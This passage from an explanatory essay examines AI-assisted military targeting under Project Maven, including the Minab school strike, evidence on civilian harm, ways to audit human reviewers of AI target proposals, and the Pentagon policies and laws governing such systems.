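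The approval rate alone does not show whether this has happened, because two teams can have the same rate when only one of them is telling wrong proposals from right ones. Suppose each team receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and approves 950. The first team rejects exactly the 50 wrong ones. The second rejects 50 at random, which on average removes two or three of the wrong ones and leaves about 47.

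The War on the Rocks essay describes a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options reach the commander. He can reject a bad target but can't choose a better one that the ranking left out. The essay adds that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time the software saved.

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting reply that older methods left people even less time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that staff had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that rate, an analyst had about 22 minutes for analysis in a 12-hour shift. If software cut data gathering to half the shift, the analyst would have six hours. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment.

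Those six hours benefit the people under the bombs only if commanders reserve them for analysis. If the analyst's list grows by more than about 17 times, he has less time for each target than before. Evidence from CSIS points towards that risk. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That is an impressive saving of labour, but it means that each person handled about 100 times as many targets, and the exercises don't show that anyone thought about them for longer.

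The evidence on harm is thin. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven's AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn*, the version published by the monitoring group Airwars, describes the work as an analysis of early military AI in Somalia. An increase in civilian deaths after the software arrived does not prove that the software caused it. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, and that alone could raise civilian deaths. Still, given the study's findings, the burden of proof is on those who claim that AI has made strikes safer.

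Minab also counts against the optimistic reply. Officials say Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. On their account, nobody used the time saved to get a current picture of the school, which suggests that the command used it to strike more targets sooner. Another command could use the same software more carefully, so the failure doesn't show that faster analysis can never help. The War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. At Minab, a much simpler check might have been enough. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any mismatch.

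### Auditing the reviewers

An armed force could measure reviewers' control directly by adding known mistakes to its exercises, as it could with air-defence crews. For example, trainers could give a team 1,000 proposals, including 50 with mislabelled vehicles or outdated records. If the reviewers stopped 48 of the 50 with 15 minutes per proposal but only 20 with three minutes, the commander would know that the faster tempo let through 28 more wrong targets. The commander should also count the valid targets they reject. Nobody has published such a test of Maven.

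To audit a real operation, investigators need to reconstruct what each reviewer saw. The inquiry into the 2021 Kabul strike was able to do this for the analysts who had watched the video. For a proposal from Maven, the log would have to record the date of every image, the source of the site's classification, the model version, the label and ranking the model assigned, and how long the reviewer had each item open. It should also record rejections and the reasons for them, because otherwise investigators would learn about the reviewers only from strikes that went wrong.

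A log can show that a reviewer never opened an image, but it can't show that he thought carefully about what was in it, since he may have left it open while he was away from the screen. It can also show whether reviewers ignored accurate evidence or never had it, the two kinds of failure at issue in Minab.

### What the rules require

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what a system can and cannot do.

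The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement, and it sets no minimum time for review. In March 2026, Manson wrote that the "appropriate levels" wording was still Pentagon policy. She called it vague and said it implied supervision rather than human decision-making. The directive concerns weapons with autonomous functions. At Minab, according to the available accounts, people selected a fixed building and launched missiles at it, so a rule about autonomous weapons would have done little to make them check the list.

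The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy fits Maven better because it covers military AI in general. The United States launched it, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. States should also make sure that the relevant personnel can audit the systems' methods and data sources. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides how much training is enough.

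The law of war applies whether or not anyone uses AI. The United States has not ratified the First Additional Protocol, but since July 2023 the Pentagon has told commanders, in its law of war manual, to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. An outdated database entry is also available information, so the presumption protects a school only if someone has to check the entry's age. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

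Current strategy puts more emphasis on speed. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. He also called for making "AI-enabled decisionmaking" the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plans for command and control. Manson notes that the push for faster adoption comes with a testing requirement, but that the public has seen few examples of what the testing involves.

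*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or publish an account after AI-assisted targeting causes grave civilian harm. In October, a defence bill before the House of Representatives would have required the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. Officials had told Bloomberg that the report was nearly complete months earlier, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was ongoing.
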